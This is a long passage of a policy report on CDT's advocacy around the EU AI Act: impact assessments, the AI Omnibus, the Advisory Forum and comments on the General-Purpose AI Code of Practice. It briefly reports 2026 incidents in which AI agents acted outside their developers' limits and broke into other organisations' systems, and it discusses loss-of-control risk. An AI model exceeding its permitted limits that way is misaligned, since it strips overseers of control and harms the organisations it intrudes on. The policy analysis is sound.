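# The Center for Democracy &amp; Technology and the EU AI Act: fundamental rights impact assessments and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

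## CDT Europe, the AI Governance Lab and the law they work on

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is a non-profit organisation that works on civil rights and civil liberties in technology policy. It has offices in Washington, D.C., and Brussels. The Brussels office, CDT Europe, works on European legislation, including the AI Act. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages, and the EU has since postponed some of them.

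CDT has argued at length over two instruments that the Act provides for. One is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some organisations must complete in writing before they first use an AI system in a sensitive field. The other is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that sets out how developers of large AI models can meet their duties under the Act. Both disputes are about how much a company or public body must find out and record about how its AI may affect people's rights.

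### The Brussels office and the Washington lab

CDT was founded in 1994, according to *Center for Democracy and Technology*, a page by the American Packard Foundation that also lists two grants to CDT totaling $1.95 million. CDT Europe is a legally separate international not-for-profit association under Belgian law, with its own board. Its first full year of operation was 2020, according to its *Europe Office* page.

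CDT Europe (2025) divides its work into three programmes, on online expression, surveillance and AI. The AI programme, Equity & Data, wants developers and deployers of "AI systems and models" to assess, document and address the risks to human rights. The Act treats systems and models quite differently. Laura Lázaro Cabrera directs the programme and is also the office's Deputy Director and Counsel. She and Iverna McGowan, then director of the office, wrote CDT Europe's introductory guide to the law, *A Series on the EU AI Act*, which came out on 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament approved the Act. Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan (2024) mostly explained the text but criticised it in places. For instance, they doubted whether some of the Act's prohibitions were really prohibitions, given their broad exceptions.

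The AI Governance Lab is part of CDT's Washington operation. CDT's newsletter *AI Regulation Heats Up* announced in October 2023 that the lab would deal directly with AI companies, support public-interest advocates and advise policymakers on standards and good practice. Its founding director, Miranda Bogen, came from Meta, where she had guided responsible-AI practices, according to *Miranda Bogen*, a profile by the Washington think tank ITIF. Kevin Bankston, formerly of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, joined as senior adviser. The first funders included the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment, according to Biometric Update's *New public policy group forms to address AI risks*.

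The lab's research is technical and mostly addressed to people who build or audit AI. Its first major report, which CDT (2024) announced in May 2024, covers demographic measurement in 120 pages, meaning how an organisation can find out enough about the people its AI affects to detect bias against some of them. When CDT (2025) summarised the lab's output in August 2025, the list included personalised AI, AI agents, the safety training of models and "AI assurance" (checking that an AI system works as intended), but not the EU AI Act. CDT Europe, by contrast, is named on the guide to the Act and on the coalition letter described below. It is reasonable to assume that the Brussels office produces the European submissions and can draw on the lab's research, and to credit the lab only for European documents that name it.

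Some of CDT's donors are companies that the Act regulates. According to CDT's *Financials*, its US income in 2024 was about $10.5 million, with 56 per cent from foundations and 24 per cent from corporations. Google and Meta each gave $500,000 or more, Microsoft and Amazon at least $100,000 each, OpenAI at least $50,000 and Anthropic at least $10,000. All six develop general-purpose models. CDT Europe, the Belgian association, accepts no donations from private companies, but its American sister organisation does. For 2022, CDT Europe lists only foundations and foundation-backed funds, among them the Open Society Foundations, the European AI & Society Fund and the Mozilla Foundation. Both organisations state that funders have no influence over what they publish. CDT Europe later asked for heavier duties on several of CDT's corporate donors, which would be unlikely if those donors controlled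 its positions.

### Systems and models

The Act sorts AI systems by risk and bans the practices in the highest category. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate imagery, takes effect in December 2026. The lowest category covers the many systems that pose little or no risk. High-risk systems, the category just below the banned practices, carry the heaviest duties.

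A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that must already pass an assessment under other EU law, such as software in robot-assisted surgery. Or it may be used in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is always high-risk if it profiles people. Otherwise, it is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The company that makes the system initially decides whether it is exempt. Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan drew attention to how much this leaves to the company, which must record its reasoning but show it to the authorities only when they ask.

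The Act divides responsibility for high-risk systems mainly between the provider and the deployer. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, control data quality, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and put the system through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. The deployer, which uses the system in its own work, must monitor it and keep its logs. Some deployers must also carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. National market surveillance authorities, a type of body that already existed under EU product-safety law, do most of the supervision. Each member state largely chooses its own, and the CDT Europe guide warned that expertise and approach could differ between countries. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of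 worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

In 2026 the EU adopted the AI Omnibus, a regulation that amended the Act and postponed its rules on high-risk systems. The impact-assessment duty now applies from 2 December 2027 (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and gave the EU more time.

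The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. Under the Act, every AI system contains a model, but a model alone is not a system. Suppose a company trains a large language model, a software firm builds a tool on top of it that sorts job applications, and an employer buys the tool. The company that trained the model is the provider of a general-purpose model. The software firm is a downstream provider and, because hiring is on the Annex III list, also the provider of a high-risk system. The employer is the deployer.

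The Act sets separate rules for the three because the high-risk category depends on what a system is for, and a general-purpose model has no particular purpose when its developer releases it. A law that looked only at uses would miss the developer, who is the only one of the three who knows what data went into the model and is usually best placed to test what the model can do and to change it. The Act therefore gives the developer duties that do not depend on any particular use.

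Article 53 contains the duties for every provider of a general-purpose model:

- keep technical documentation of the model;
- give downstream providers the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers of open-source models, whose parameters anyone can inspect and reuse, do not have to meet the first two duties. This exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Article 55 also requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep them secure against attack.

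A model carries that burden if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Because that standard moves and is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Training compute is only a proxy for danger, but a developer can count it. The provider of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and may try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can access.

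The split between models and systems leaves it unclear who should look for some harms, and no threshold solves this. In the hiring example, a bias against some group of applicants may come from the language model but appear only when the tool starts sorting real people. One can argue that the model's developer should look for it, since the developer can fix it for every product at once, or that the software firm and the employer should, since only they know who the applicants are and what is at stake. The Act does not settle how far each must go, and it leaves much of the answer for models to the Code of Practice.

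### How the Code came about

Articles 53 and 55 state their duties briefly, and Article 56 provides for codes of practice to supply the detail. It makes the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising general-purpose models, responsible for starting the drafting. The Office may invite model providers and national authorities to participate in drawing up a code, whereas civil-society organisations, academics and others "may support the process".

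The Office opened the process to nearly 1,000 participants in four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered risk assessment, technical mitigation and governance for models that pose systemic risk. Independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text and published three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Participants commented on each draft and could argue for changes, but the chairs decided what went into the next version.

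The Commission received the final text of the Code on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders. Of its three chapters, Transparency and Copyright concern all providers of general-purpose models, while Safety and Security concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models.

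Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can show that it meets the relevant duties of the Act by following the Code, which the Commission says will reduce paperwork and increase legal certainty. A company that does not sign has the same duties and must prove compliance in some other way. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models that were already on the market. A civil-society group might care a good deal about the wording of the Code, even though it is voluntary, because a signatory has little reason to carry out a particular kind of risk assessment if the Code does not ask for it.

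### Written comments, letters and the Advisory Forum

Commenting on drafts is the most direct way for an organisation like CDT Europe to affect that wording, and it commented during the Code's drafting rounds. But the body that runs a consultation picks the subject and the deadline, and commenters need enough time to read a long legal draft. Coalition letters take less work, and groups can send them at any time. They can show that many groups share a complaint, but nobody has to answer them.

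Article 67 of the Act also sets up a standing Advisory Forum, with members from civil society, academia and industry. It advises the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit. A separate Scientific Panel of independent experts advises on general-purpose models. The Forum's power is modest, since it gives opinions and recommendations at the request of the Board or the Commission. In 2024, Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan described its input as largely voluntary.

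The Commission was slow to set up the Forum. The call for candidates closed in September 2025, and seven months later the Commission had announced neither the members nor a first meeting. In April 2026 thirty organisations, including CDT Europe, and five individuals complained to the head of the AI Office in a letter published by Statewatch, *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. Their best argument was that the lack of a formal body limited who could be heard. Discussions about prohibitions, high-risk classification and fundamental-rights duties were taking place mainly between the AI Office and the AI Board, they wrote, and contributing required contacts, institutional knowledge and a base near Brussels. CDT Europe has all of these, but the groups that work with the people most exposed to AI's harms often do not.

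The Commission appointed the Forum and a Scientific Panel of 60 experts on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). It says it chose 174 Forum members from more than 700 applications, for two-year terms that it can renew once. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, its cybersecurity agency and three European standards bodies have permanent seats on the Forum.

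By then, processes including work on guidelines and on the AI Omnibus had gone ahead without the Forum, according to *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which had coordinated the April letter. ECNL also objected to the membership. Of the 174 members, 36 (about 21 per cent) represent organisations registered as non-profits, and ECNL concluded that only a fifth of the seats go to groups that advance rights and the public interest. This is a rough measure because it infers purpose from legal form. A trade association can also be a non-profit, and an academic member may care about rights as much as any campaigner. Still, the Act calls for balanced representation, and a fifth is a small share for the groups that had pressed hardest for the Forum to start work.

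In July ECNL still listed the rules of procedure and the choice of chairs as open questions. At their second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the members adopted the rules and elected two co-chairs for the next two years, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe represents the Forum's non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes, chief operating officer of the Portuguese data-analytics company Starkdata, represents its commercial views. Non-commercial members thus have one of the two chairs, a better position than the number of non-profits in the Forum would suggest. They seem to have less influence over the agenda. At the same meeting the AI Office presented the subjects on which it would like advice, and members split into groups to discuss AI companions or AI agents, as well as the Forum's future work.

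## Fundamental rights impact assessments in the AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no fundamental rights impact assessment. It placed most of its requirements on providers, who had to check a high-risk system before selling it, and few on the organisations that would use it, which the drafts called "users" and the final Act calls "deployers". A provider can test a system for accuracy and bias, but it cannot foresee how every customer will use it, or on whom.

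In November 2021, 114 civil society organisations asked the EU to close this gap in a joint statement, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), published by Amnesty International. They wanted every user of a high-risk system to carry out an assessment before each deployment. The user would identify the groups likely to be affected, assess the effects on their rights, accessibility for disabled people, the environment and the wider public interest, and upload the results to a public EU database. In April 2023 the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 (2023) also asked that users involve civil society and affected people in the assessment. More than 60 groups supported impact assessments in an open letter coordinated by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and two other networks. The European Parliament added an assessment during the negotiations, and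 the final Act includes one, but it covers far fewer deployers than the campaigners wanted.

CDT worked with other organisations in the AI Coordination Group, where civil society leaders planned joint advocacy during the negotiations, according to its March 2024 newsletter, *The EU's AI Act Is Finalized; a Mixed Bag for Human Rights*. Its Brussels office, CDT Europe, had also responded to the 2021 proposal with a submission criticising the lack of a rights-based approach and the broad exceptions to the ban on remote biometric surveillance by police. In a February 2023 briefing, *The Human Rights Risks of Facial Recognition AI Tech in Policing*, it complained that the draft put "very minimal obligations" on users and contained hardly any meaningful assessment of fundamental rights.

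The briefing's main demands concerned the police and migration authorities. CDT Europe wanted the Act to ban the use in public spaces of untargeted scanning, which compares every face in a crowd with a watchlist. For targeted scanning, which tries to identify one person from a photograph, it asked that the police get a court's authorisation before using it, that a match never be the sole basis for an arrest, and that suspects learn how the police had used the system. Court authorisation is a stricter control than an impact assessment, because the police would need someone else's permission.

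CDT Europe also opposed the member states' December 2022 negotiating position, which would have excluded border areas from the definition of public spaces and exempted police and migration authorities from registering their high-risk systems in the EU database. The final Act requires these authorities to register, but they give only limited information, in a non-public section of the database, according to Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024).

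When Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe called it "a mixed bag". She welcomed the prominence of privacy and other human rights in the text but thought it had too many exemptions, which could put people at risk, particularly at borders. The newsletter also included concerns that the exceptions for facial recognition could allow police to scan faces widely in the streets, and that governments could overuse the national security exemption. CDT Europe had raised concerns about facial recognition and borders a year earlier, with little success. It was more positive about the Act's treatment of privacy. Lazaro Cabrera (2024) pointed out in *Pt. 2*, the second explainer in CDT Europe's series on the law, that the Act calls for privacy safeguards throughout a system's life.

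### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires fundamental rights impact assessments for high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III, apart from critical infrastructure. The requirement does not cover systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must assess any system within this scope. Other private companies must do so only if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

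The deployer must complete the assessment before it first uses the system, and must cover:

- how it will use the system in its own work, in line with the purpose the provider intended;
- for how long and how often it will use it;
- which categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account what the provider has disclosed;
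- how humans will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and its procedure for complaints.

In similar cases, a deployer can rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider has carried out. The deployer must update the information if it considers that anything on the list has changed. The article sets no interval for reviews, so a deployer that does not look for changes may well miss them.

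The deployer then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, with a completed questionnaire based on a template from the AI Office. The deployer may be exempt from this step if an authority has allowed the system onto the market without a conformity assessment for exceptional reasons, such as public security. As Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan pointed out, no other assessment of a high-risk system goes to an authority automatically. Providers keep their conformity assessments and hand them over only on request. Public bodies must also enter a summary of their findings in the EU database, but private deployers do not have to register their use of a system, an omission that Amnesty International criticised. Article 27 does not require anyone to publish the full assessment or consult the people the system affects.

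Many deployers will already have written a similar assessment under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a data protection impact assessment when an organisation plans to process personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. That assessment starts from the data, whereas Article 27 covers harm to any fundamental right, including harm that has little to do with data handling. Under the article's original wording, the new assessment was to "complement" the older one, and deployers had to work out how. The AI Omnibus replaced this wording in 2026. Deployers can now refer to the relevant sections of their data protection assessment or copy them in, and the AI Office's template must allow for both.

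### Two users of the same screening tool

A public employment office and a private retailer might both buy the same system for ranking CVs. The system is high-risk in both places because it profiles people to help decide who gets a job, and the provider has put it through the same conformity assessment for both customers.

The employment office is a public body, so it must carry out the assessment. It might write that its staff will use the rankings to choose candidates for vacancies, and that the system may rank people too low if they have foreign qualifications or have spent years caring for relatives. It might decide that a caseworker will review every low score, and explain how a jobseeker can complain. It would send the results to the market surveillance authority. The retailer does not have to carry out the assessment, even if it screens far more applicants than the office. It must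 still monitor the system, keep logs and tell applicants that it is using high-risk AI, and it may well need a data protection assessment.

The case for treating the employment office and the retailer differently is that a jobseeker cannot take their claim to a competing office, and that public bodies have direct duties to respect fundamental rights. This is less persuasive in hiring than for most private services, because an applicant the retailer turns down can apply elsewhere but may be assessed by the same system at other employers.

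In March 2025, the drafters of the Code of Practice proposed to leave most risks to fundamental rights to other laws and other parts of the Act. CDT Europe's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that Article 27 leaves out "the vast majority of entities", since it covers only public authorities and some private companies. This objection is clearly right for employment, at least.

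Article 9 requires the provider of every high-risk system to manage its risks, including risks to fundamental rights, whoever the customer is, so it could also protect the retailer's applicants. However, it only covers risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. If a bias comes from another company's language model, redesigning the screening tool would probably not change the model, so in CDT Europe's view Article 9 does not cover the risk.

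That conclusion is too broad. The firm cannot retrain the model, but it can choose a different one, remove names and addresses from CVs before the model processes them, or test the rankings and warn its customers about what it finds. These are all matters of design or technical information. CDT Europe's argument is stronger for a bias that the firm cannot detect or correct, perhaps because it knows too little about the model's training data.

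The Omnibus partly addresses this problem. As amended, Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, and a breach can lead to a fine. The deployer's assessment depends on the same information, so an employment office could fill in every heading carefully and still miss a bias that nobody further up the supply chain had reported.

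### Objections to a wider duty

If the retailer already has to assess its use of personal data, a second document may mostly repeat the first. The retailer may also know too little about the tool to write it. Thousands of employers could buy the same tool, and most would have little information beyond the provider's own description. Letting them reuse existing assessments would reduce the work, but it would also remove much of the benefit, since deployers are asked to write assessments to provide information about their particular circumstances.

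Some deployers also lack the data to find out whether a system discriminates. An employment office that does not know its applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as sensitive data, cannot easily check whether a tool ranks an ethnic minority lower. The Omnibus now lets deployers process such data to detect and correct bias, when strictly necessary and under strict conditions, but does not require them to check for bias.

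Self-assessment itself may not achieve much. Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan noted in 2024 that a deployer can launch a system that did badly in its own assessment. The authority does not have to approve the assessment, and has no explicit power to stop a deployment because of a poor result. It has a general power to order corrective action or withdrawal when a system poses a risk to fundamental rights, but it would have to read the assessment and decide to act. This weakens the case for simply extending Article 27 to private employers, because a duty with so few consequences could produce a lot of paperwork without protecting people much.

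A fundamental rights impact assessment may be useful as evidence in discrimination cases. In EU discrimination law, a claimant who establishes a preliminary case shifts the burden of proof to the defendant, but it is hard to establish one against an opaque algorithm. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026) argue in *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them* that the Act's documentation and registration duties can help claimants do so. For example, a record showing that an employment office had foreseen a problem with foreign qualifications would be valuable to someone with a foreign degree whom the office had passed over. That person would probably see only the public summary of the assessment, though equality bodies can request documents from the market surveillance authority.

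### The AI Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, as part of a wider package of changes to EU digital law. In March 2026, before the final negotiations, Lazaro Cabrera and Maier of CDT Europe wrote that the Omnibus would significantly weaken the Act's safeguards. They asked lawmakers to apply the high-risk rules promptly, strengthen the protection of sensitive data and close loopholes. They also wanted better ways to seek redress, because the Act's complaints procedure does not oblige an authority to investigate or even reply.

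Other groups wanted to stop the Omnibus altogether. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, forty organisations asked the EU institutions to reject it. After negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, Amnesty International (2026) and eight other groups, including European Digital Rights, called on Parliament and the member states to vote it down. CDT Europe is not a named signatory of either appeal, and its staff had argued for improving the text rather than rejecting it.

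Parliament adopted the Omnibus on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states, on 29 June. It became law on 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That was six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Annex III areas, including those that Article 27 covers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) by pointing out that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

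The high-risk rules do not apply to a system already on the market before their starting date unless its design later changes significantly, so postponing that date also exempts systems marketed during the extra sixteen months. One sale before the deadline is enough to exempt later sales of the same model. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* warns that providers are likely to rush non-compliant systems to market in the meantime. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, so an employment office would eventually have to assess an older tool, but a bank with an older credit-scoring system has no such deadline. Because providers update AI systems often, much will depend on what counts as a significant change.

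Whether Article 27 applies also depends on whether a system counts as high-risk. If a provider properly concludes that its system is exempt, its customers do not have to assess it under the article. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that CDT Europe has asked the Commission to revise its draft guidelines on high-risk classification, warning that several examples could lead to inconsistent application.

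Deployers that have to carry out an assessment will need the AI Office's template, because they must submit it with their results. The Omnibus still leaves the template for the Office to develop and sets no deadline.

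## CDT's comments on the first draft of the Code

The AI Office published the first draft of the Code of Practice on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Participants had two weeks to comment. CDT Europe sent ten pages of comments on the risks the Code should list, free expression, the information that model developers should give to companies building on their models, and open-source releases.

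### The draft's list of systemic risks

The risk taxonomy was in Measure 6 of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). It named six risks that signatories would have to treat as systemic:

- cyber offence, such as discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, meaning help with developing, acquiring or using such weapons;
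- loss of control over powerful autonomous models;
- automated use of models for AI research, which could make AI development much faster and less predictable;
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation, including disinformation and election interference;
- large-scale illegal discrimination.

Signatories could add other risks, and the chairs' suggestions included large-scale privacy infringements and surveillance. The chairs also asked participants how the taxonomy should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), sexual images of people made or shared without their consent.

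The chairs described the list as non-exhaustive, but considering any further risks would be optional.

### Evidenced and speculative risks

CDT Europe thought the chairs had listed the risks in the wrong order. Cyber offence and weapons came first, although there was no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger from existing technologies. Loss of control was also on the list, though it was hard even to define. Discrimination came last, although researchers had already found it in models on the market.

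The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and both CDT Europe and the chairs could appeal to that definition. If one harm is certain to affect 10,000 people a year, and another has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of killing ten million, the expected number of victims is 10,000 a year in both cases. If the chance of the second harm is instead one in 100,000, its expected number of victims falls to 100. Probably no one in 2024 could have estimated the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack that precisely. CDT Europe wanted providers to start with harms they could already observe. The chairs preferred stricter measures for "uncertain risks of severe harm", under which a provider might have to reduce such a risk or show convincingly that it was extremely unlikely.

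CDT Europe judged likelihood by marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with the internet and other tools. Its main source was *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, including Miranda Bogen and Kevin Bankston of CDT. They argue that a risk analysis should first identify the threat and establish the existing risk and defences. It should then assess how much risk the model adds and how easily new defences could counter it, and state its assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this framework and found six incomplete.

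They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk to be low in automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for NCII, because people with little technical skill could use open models adapted to produce sexual images of a specific person, and many of these models ran on a laptop or phone.

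The paper by Kapoor and colleagues is weaker support than CDT Europe needed. It concerns models whose parameters anyone can download, whereas the Code also covers closed models. The paper leaves out scenarios in which AI takes over, so it can't support claims about loss of control. For most kinds of misuse, Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to judge the risk, and they did not conclude that the risk was low.

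On loss of control, CDT Europe relied on comments that CDT (2024) had sent to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency. CDT considered fears of "rogue" AI speculative because the main arguments for them were older than large language models and it was unclear how a model would gain control of the physical assets needed to cause a catastrophe. It added that nobody should dismiss the concern out of hand, since even a very unlikely catastrophe could matter a great deal. On biological weapons, CDT cited experiments by RAND and OpenAI in which teams planning a mock attack did not do significantly better with a language model than with only the internet.

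NTIA's *Public Safety* supported CDT's view of the models available in 2024, but warned that later models might pose weapons risks, especially if they became much better at multi-step reasoning. The chairs meant the Code to suit models released from 2025 on, so experiments on GPT-4 and its contemporaries could not settle what belonged on the list.

CDT Europe also worried that work on speculative risks would use up the limited resources of small companies and open-source projects. This concern is not very convincing for this part of the Code, because the chairs had assumed that only a small number of providers would have models with systemic risk. A company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford to test both whether it is biased and whether it helps with weapons.

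### The changes CDT Europe asked for

CDT Europe wanted to remove both "large-scale" and "illegal" from the discrimination risk. It argued that "large-scale" was unnecessary, since use in so many products is already part of what makes general-purpose models risky, and that the term could lead providers to neglect small minorities. It considered "illegal" too narrow because it is unclear how discrimination law applies to these models and because the law protects only certain characteristics. A model that marked down job applicants from poor neighbourhoods might not break any discrimination law, since EU law does not list socio-economic status as a protected characteristic. Yet the AI Act bans some systems that exploit people's social or economic vulnerability.

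CDT Europe proposed covering bias in any highly consequential decision instead. It borrowed a test from the GDPR, which restricts automated decisions that have legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly" affect them. The submission cites Article 20 for this test, but the quoted words come from Article 22; Article 20 is about transferring one's data to another service. The error does not affect the argument, and CDT Europe cited good evidence of bias: Armstrong and colleagues on race and gender bias in GPT's hiring judgements, Omiye and colleagues on race-based medicine in language models, and Hofmann and colleagues on dialect prejudice.

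CDT Europe also asked the chairs to add child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) to the Code's list of systemic risks. The most effective defences against CSAM recognise images that investigators have already identified, so they miss newly generated ones. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already treats gender-based violence as a systemic risk for the largest platforms, where NCII often spreads. CDT Europe argued that the Code should also treat it as a systemic risk for the models that generate NCII.

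The marginal-risk evidence supports this request better than it supports any other in the submission. But an image model that runs on a phone probably took far less computing power to train than the Act's threshold for systemic risk, so its developer would not have to assess anything on the list. The addition would matter only for larger models. Closed commercial products also produce such images. CDT had pointed out that the fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 were made with a Microsoft tool that used OpenAI's DALL-E.

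CDT Europe made a stronger case for adding privacy than for adding mass surveillance. On privacy, it cited Carlini and colleagues, who found that models memorise more of their training data as they grow, which makes memorisation a particular problem for the largest models. On surveillance, it said little more than that models can process personal data indiscriminately and on a large scale. It also cited a Dutch fine for scraping personal data from the web, but the company fined, Clearview, works on facial recognition.

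Finally, CDT Europe asked the chairs to put the least speculative risks first, or to make clear that the order was random.

### The case for severe risks, and what happened in 2026

Other commenters wanted a shorter list that kept the severe risks. Among them were Miles Brundage, who had been head of policy research at OpenAI, and Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, an American research centre. In *On the EU AI Code of Practice*, they argued that the Code should cover only risks that a developer can measure before release, and should add new ones only if they were extreme, for example equivalent to more than $10 billion in damage. They kept the first five risks on the draft's list and left out discrimination.

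The drafters did not explain why discrimination fails their test. A developer can check a model for hiring bias before release by giving it CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. It cannot know how many people the bias will eventually affect, but the same is true of a cyberattack. A better argument for the drafters' priorities is that some severe harms are irreversible. A developer can correct a biased hiring model after release, and courts can compensate at least some of the victims, but amending the Code after an engineered pandemic would be too late to prevent the harm.

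Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) sided with CDT Europe against "remote and speculative risks". Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, suspected the chairs had chosen risks that large developers already covered in their own safety policies, because those companies would accept them more readily. But it doubted that a developer could assess discrimination properly without knowing how customers would use the model. CAIDP, an AI policy group, wanted the list to include "fundamental rights violations at scale".

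In 2026, AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set in a series of incidents, and in some cases broke into other organisations' computer systems. This weakens CDT's judgement that cyber offence and loss of control were too speculative to rank so high. The incidents were not catastrophes, and they are not evidence about the risk of biological weapons, but they are clear evidence of cyber offence and some loss of control. If CDT Europe still ranked risks by evidence, it would have to move both up. The incidents also show a weakness in that method, which ranks a new risk highly only after something has gone wrong.

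CDT Europe's judgement on intimate imagery has held up better. The AI Omnibus, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, added bans on AI systems that generate CSAM or NCII. Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026) explains that marketing such a system, putting it into service or using it has been illegal since 2 December 2026. The NCII ban covers realistic images of identifiable people, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

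The bans cover "nudifier" apps and other systems whose purpose is to make this material. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, they also cover systems that produce it as a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. The Commission had not proposed these bans. The Council and Parliament each added a ban in their negotiating positions, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

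AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group, supported a ban because existing rules such as the Digital Services Act mainly deal with how these images spread. CDT Europe had pointed to the same gap in 2024, and lawmakers evidently agreed that the law should also deal with making the images. However, their decision to ban systems gives only limited support for adding NCII to the Code's list of risks for the largest models. A ban can also reach small image models that the list would miss.

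CDT still held this view in March 2025, when it objected that the third draft made assessing discrimination and privacy risks optional. That objection came more than a year before the agent incidents, so it does not show how CDT would rank loss of control today.

### Free expression

The chairs called for protecting fundamental rights but did not mention free expression. CDT Europe feared that providers trying to reduce vaguely defined risks would suppress lawful speech. Research that leads to a vaccine can look much like research that leads to a weapon, every political campaign tries to persuade, and people disagree about what counts as disinformation, often along political lines.

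CDT Europe therefore asked for narrower definitions, and for safeguards based on how people use a model rather than what they write. For example, a provider might look for an account that produces thousands of near-identical posts, without judging whether the posts are true. This works for a model that the provider hosts, but as Kapoor and colleagues point out, the developer of an open model generally cannot see what people do with it on their own computers.

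CDT Europe admitted that adding CSAM and NCII to the list could also restrict lawful speech. A provider trying to prevent such images might block sex education or make the model worse at generating non-sexual content. CDT Europe still wanted both on the list, and asked providers to consider free expression when choosing their safeguards. But it defined neither term, which is odd given that it complained of vague definitions in the same submission. The Omnibus is more precise. According to Cuatrecasas, altering an existing image does not count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of a person's intimate parts nor changes the nature of any sexual activity shown.

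CDT Europe did not address another inconsistency in its comments. It argued for removing "illegal" from the discrimination risk partly because the other listed risks also cover lawful conduct, but two pages later it criticised those risks as too broad. Its proposal on discrimination is still defensible because it covers only consequential decisions about people, such as hiring, where providers would have much less lawful speech to suppress.

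### What downstream providers need to know

The draft required developers to document their models for the AI Office and for downstream providers. Downstream providers would learn about a model's intended tasks, basic architecture, licence and main types of training data, but CDT Europe thought they needed considerably more information.

| Information about the model | Who would get it under the first draft | Who should get it, according to CDT Europe |
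|---|---|---|
| Training process and reasons for design choices | AI Office | AI Office and downstream providers |
| Methods for detecting unsuitable or biased data | AI Office | AI Office and downstream providers |
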